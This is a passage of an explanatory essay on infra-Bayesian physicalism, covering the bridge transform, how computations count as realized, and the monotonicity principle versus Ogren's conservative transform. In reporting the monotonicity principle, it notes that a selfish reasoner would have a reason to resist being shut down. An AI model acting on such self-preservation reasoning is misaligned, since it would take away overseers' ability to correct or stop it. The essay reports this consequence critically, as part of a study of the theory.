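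The reasoner can't use a single probability distribution, because every program would then be running in every world. Suppose the screen is blank and the reasoner gives r = 0 and r = 1 a probability of one half each. For r to be unrealized, θ would have to put one half on (0, {0, 1}, blank) and one half on (1, {0, 1}, blank). Let s send everything to 0. Then θₛ gives r = 0 a probability of 1, but the hypothesis allows at most one half, so θ fails. The only θ with a total of 1 that passes pairs r = 0 with {0} and r = 1 with {1}, so r is realized. The same calculation works for any single distribution. If the reasoner instead lets the probability of r = 0 be anything from 0 to 1, the θ that leaves r unrealized passes.

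The transform can also give degrees of realization. Suppose the screen shows r's output correctly with probability 0.9. If r = 0, it shows 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and if r = 1, these probabilities are swapped. The two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability that r is not realized. The screen behaves as if it showed r's output 80 per cent of the time and otherwise showed 0 or 1 with equal probability.

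*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions whether it is fully principled to require the second condition for every function s. A computational universe lists the outputs of many programs, and an arbitrary s can scramble that list regardless of which output belongs to which program.

### Two programs that always agree

Let c be a program that applies the counter's two rules to the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and returns the last output. Let p be a program that does the same with the parity keeper's single rule. Both return 1. A screen in the world displays p's result.

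If the hypothesis leaves open whether c and p agree, it allows two computational universes when the screen shows 1. In one, c and p are both 1. In the other, c is 0 and p is 1. Since p is 1 in both but c differs, p is realized and c need not be.

Now suppose the reasoner has proved that the two programs always agree, and drops the pairings in which they differ. A screen that shows 1 is then compatible only with c = 1 and p = 1, so both programs are realized, even though the world is the same as before.

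Under this theory, once the reasoner knows that two programs return the same result, a world that realizes one also realizes the other, even if the programs reach that result differently. In this respect the theory matches the behaviourist approach to finding oneself, at least for a reasoner that knows enough mathematics.

We can recover some of the internal structure by asking about more programs. Let h return the value of the counter's high cell after 1, 0, 1, 1, which is 1. In the wired counter's world, the high cell holds whatever h returns, so h is realized. In a world with only the parity keeper's working cell, nothing depends on h. If the hypothesis leaves the value of h open, h need not be realized there, so whether h is realized can distinguish the two worlds.

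But anyone can work out that h is 1, and a reasoner that builds this into every hypothesis will find h realized in both the parity keeper's world and the stone's. Leaving too much open causes the opposite problem. Suppose r′ is the program r with one variable renamed. If the hypothesis leaves open whether r and r′ agree, a world that runs r need not count as running r′. So this test still requires choosing a level of detail, which now means choosing which mathematical facts to treat as settled.

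Kosoy and Appel ask whether realization is objective, since a hypothesis seems to be only what one reasoner believes. They tentatively answer that the reasoner is part of the physical universe, so once it has worked out h and holds the result in memory, the universe depends on h. This is a good answer for a reasoner considering its own world, but it doesn't help us when we judge a candidate world from outside, because working out h ourselves doesn't put the result into the stone's world.

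### Finding one's own code

A reasoner's source code, G, is a program that takes the history of the reasoner's observations and actions and returns its next action. A program can obtain its own text by quining, a standard programming trick, so the reasoner can ask on which histories a hypothetical world realizes G.

In Kosoy's example, a reasoner wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two possible responses by G to a red room, lifting its left hand or lifting its right. If the physical universe would have to differ between the two cases, the world is running G on the input "red room", and the reasoner should expect to see a red room. If the physical universe would be the same, the hypothesis doesn't predict a red room.

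The counter's lamp shows G's output on the sequences 1, 10, 101 and 1011, and nothing in its world depends on what G returns for 0 or 11. So if we treat the counter as a reasoner, it should expect to receive 1, 0, 1, 1. We didn't have to say where in the world it is or which wire carries its input.

The number of copies of a program makes no difference, and Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies. But they could stand side by side, or one computer could calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, and it is unclear where two copies become one. A world can still realize G both on "red room" and on "green room", and the reasoner then has two possible futures in that world.

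A world that realized G on every possible history would fit any observation, which was the worry about rocks. In this theory, such a world usually has little influence on a selfish reasoner's choices, because every experience happens there whatever the reasoner does.

Kosoy and Appel checked their definition against the standard model, in which the agent is outside its world. They treated the physical universe as the complete list of the agent's actions and observations and left G's behaviour entirely open. They proved that the realized histories are then exactly the ones that occur, and that every policy gets the same score as in the standard model. This holds only if the agent can't simulate itself on histories that don't occur. An agent that runs such simulations should, on this theory, expect to have the simulated experiences as well.

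### Which histories the reasoner answers for

To evaluate a policy, the reasoner assumes that G follows it and drops the possibilities in which G does something else. Making G follow the policy on every history would prevent the reasoner from learning. Suppose a prankster runs G with a made-up memory of having received 1, 0, 1, although nothing ever ran G on 1 or on 1, 0. If the reasoner has to choose for such copies too, it can't treat its memories as evidence.

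Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the reasoner responsible only for what it does on real histories. A history is real if, in every computational universe in α, G returns the action recorded at each step when given the history up to that step. G's actions on other histories count as part of the environment.

This excludes the prankster's copy, because G's responses to 1 and to 1, 0 are not realized. It also excludes a copy that remembers doing something G would never have done. Sleep and anaesthesia are no problem because they leave no gap in the list of observations and actions. Kosoy explained to Filan that the continuity is logical rather than physical. The earlier steps could therefore run on another machine, or even after the later ones, and the history would still be real.

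The reasoner also has a computer on which it can run programs, and it answers only for histories in which that computer gives correct results. Kosoy and Appel called the whole definition tentative. Their one result in its favour was that the definition depends only on what a policy does on histories that could arise under that policy.

### Programs that may always be running

When the screen was blank, the transform allowed {0} as well as {0, 1}. In general, if it allows a set α, it also allows any subset of α that still contains the correct computational universe. A smaller set means more realized computations, so a reasoner can be certain that a program is running but can never be certain that it isn't.

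Kosoy and Appel's reason is that any description of the world might leave something out. Suppose a machine computes r, tosses a coin, and displays r's output on heads and the opposite on tails. If we describe only the screen, 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever r is, so r need not be realized. If we also describe the coin, heads together with a 0 on the screen rules out r = 1, and r is realized. Adding detail can therefore reveal a computation we missed, and there may always be more detail to add.

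This affects which preferences such a reasoner can act on. It tries to minimize a loss that depends on the results of programs and on which programs are realized. Suppose a program w simulates a miserable life, and the reasoner assigns a loss of 10 if w is realized and 0 if it isn't. If it starts w, the loss is 10. If it leaves its machine off, w might still be running somewhere, and since the reasoner judges by the worst case, the loss is again 10. Its preference against w therefore doesn't affect its choice. If it instead assigned a loss of 0 when w is realized and 10 otherwise, it would start w.

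We can therefore assume, without loss of generality, that realizing more computations never increases the loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world can't make things worse, however much its inhabitants suffer. For a selfish reasoner, extra copies of itself are never bad and death is the worst outcome, so it has a reason to resist being shut down.

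Most people can imagine worlds that would be better not existing. Kosoy and Appel considered several explanations for the conflict between this intuition and the principle. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, the theory may be wrong, or the principle may be right and we should accept its consequences. They also suggested that nobody can be certain what death is like, so a reasoner might think death is better than the worst case. None of these explanations makes the principle an attractive account of human values.

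*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* finds the same limit in a model of an agent that observes a quantum system. The highest probability that the agent observes a given history is always 1, because a fuller description of the world could always contain a copy of the agent with that history. The paper therefore uses the highest probability that no history in a given set is realized. This is close to 1 for sets that are very unlikely under ordinary quantum mechanics and close to 0 for sets that are very likely. The exact probabilities can differ from those of quantum mechanics, and several different histories of the agent can be realized at once.

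### The conservative transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a version of the bridge transform, based on Kosoy's mathematics, without the monotonicity principle. Ogren calls the original transform liberal and the new one conservative. The conservative transform keeps only the members of the liberal one whose sets α are as large as possible. It then adds whatever results from moving them with the functions s, along with mixtures, limits and smaller contributions.

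In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. When the screen is blank and r is open, only the set {0, 1} remains, so r is definitely not realized. The reasoner can now avoid the wretched life by leaving the machine off, which makes the loss 0.

Ogren also requires that the moves by s never lead outside a hypothesis about realized computations. Such a hypothesis therefore can't imply confidence in a computation's result unless the computation is realized. It follows that if one program's result determines whether another program runs, the first must be realized too, at least if it has only two possible results. For instance, if a machine starts the counter only when a test finds that some number is prime, then a world that settles whether the counter runs also realizes the test. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis of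 this kind, and that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once.

The drawback is that learning can bring back a possibility that the reasoner had excluded. With a blank screen and r open, r does not count as realized under the conservative transform. If the reasoner then becomes certain that r = 0, r does count as realized. Under the liberal transform, learning only narrows the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in their original work but rejected it for this reason, expecting it to make learning harder. The reversal is less strange when the reasoner is part of the world, because the reasoner realizes r by working it out.

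Neither version yet has a theory of learning. Kosoy and Appel did not prove any bound on how much a reasoner would lose while learning which world it is in, though they expected a simple one when some harmless experiment reveals the answer. Kosoy has also sketched a more general definition, in which the reasoner learns about mathematics by running programs but relies on its starting assumptions about physics, because a mistake in the physical world may be irreversible. Kosoy thinks that, whichever transform it uses, a reasoner can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that it isn't.

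There is also no proof that either transform is the right one. Ogren proposes listing the properties a bridge transform should have and showing that only one operation has them all. Nobody has done this yet, and the choice of properties matters because the two existing transforms disagree about the blank screen.

### Compared with testing the components

A reasoner could instead apply Chalmers's test for combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) to each world hypothesis. That test needs only the law, the starting state and a mapping. Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs no mapping, but besides a law and a starting state, each hypothesis must include what the physical history would have been if certain programs had returned something else, and physics alone doesn't determine that.

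Filan asked whether someone has to write these links in by hand. Kosoy replied that the reasoner starts with every possible link, gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, and uses evidence to narrow them down. If a reasoner runs many programs whose results it doesn't know and later checks those results independently, the hypothesis "the screen shows the program's output" will soon fit the evidence better than a list of unrelated digits. This works for a computer that the reasoner can use, but it is harder to see how it would work for an event that nobody can repeat.

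The five candidate worlds show how much depends on the links. Suppose the hypothesis doesn't specify what outputs the counter's rules give for each sequence of inputs, but does specify that the parity rule gives the same outputs. Suppose also that, under the hypothesis, the lookup table's entries and the film's frames derive from the counter's rules.

| World | Outputs of the counter's program | Values of the high cell | Two-cell CSA |
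|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Realized for 4 sequences | Realized for 4 | Yes |
| Parity keeper | Realized for 4 | Need not be realized | No |
| Lookup table | Realized for all 30 | Need not be realized | No |
| Film | Realized for 4 | Realized for 4 | No |
| Stone | Need not be realized | Need not be realized | No |

The film does as well as the counter because its frames would have been different if the rules had given a different result. The theory doesn't distinguish computing a result from storing it. The CSA test rejected the film because its frames don't affect one another.

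The lookup table does even better on this test than the counter, because it holds the outputs for 26 sequences that never arrive. A reasoner that ran the counter's code would expect to find itself running on all of them. By the same reasoning, a complete table of a person's replies would realize every conversation in it, even if nobody ever used it. Someone who thinks such a table has no intelligence will not accept this as a test for minds.

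If the hypothesis instead treats the frames and entries as unexplained facts about the starting state, nothing in either world depends on the counter's program, and it need not be realized. Both versions of the hypothesis produce the same physical history, so we can only choose between them by simplicity. Listing the film's five frames takes ten bits, which is probably less than the counter's rules require. Listing a thousand frames would take two thousand bits, so the version that derives the frames from the rules would be much shorter. A long film would then count as running the counter while a short one might not, although the projector does the same thing in both cases.

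The CSA test does not depend on length in this way. It also distinguishes programs that reach the same result by different steps, which matters for understanding how a system works. Kanai and Ma go further in their June 2026 paper. They count one system as realizing the organisation of another only if groups of states match one to one and the systems have the same transitions, the same responses to interventions and a suitable boundary. They concede that an exact match is too demanding for realistic systems.

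Kosoy and Appel's theory is better suited to a reasoner that doesn't know what its copies are made of or how to divide the world into parts. It applies to any description of the physical universe and connects directly to decisions. But the calculation grows very quickly with the number of programs. Two programs with two possible results each give 4 computational universes and 16 sets of them, and five such programs give 32 universes and more than four billion sets. Chalmers's test of the counter involves only eight transitions once we have a mapping.
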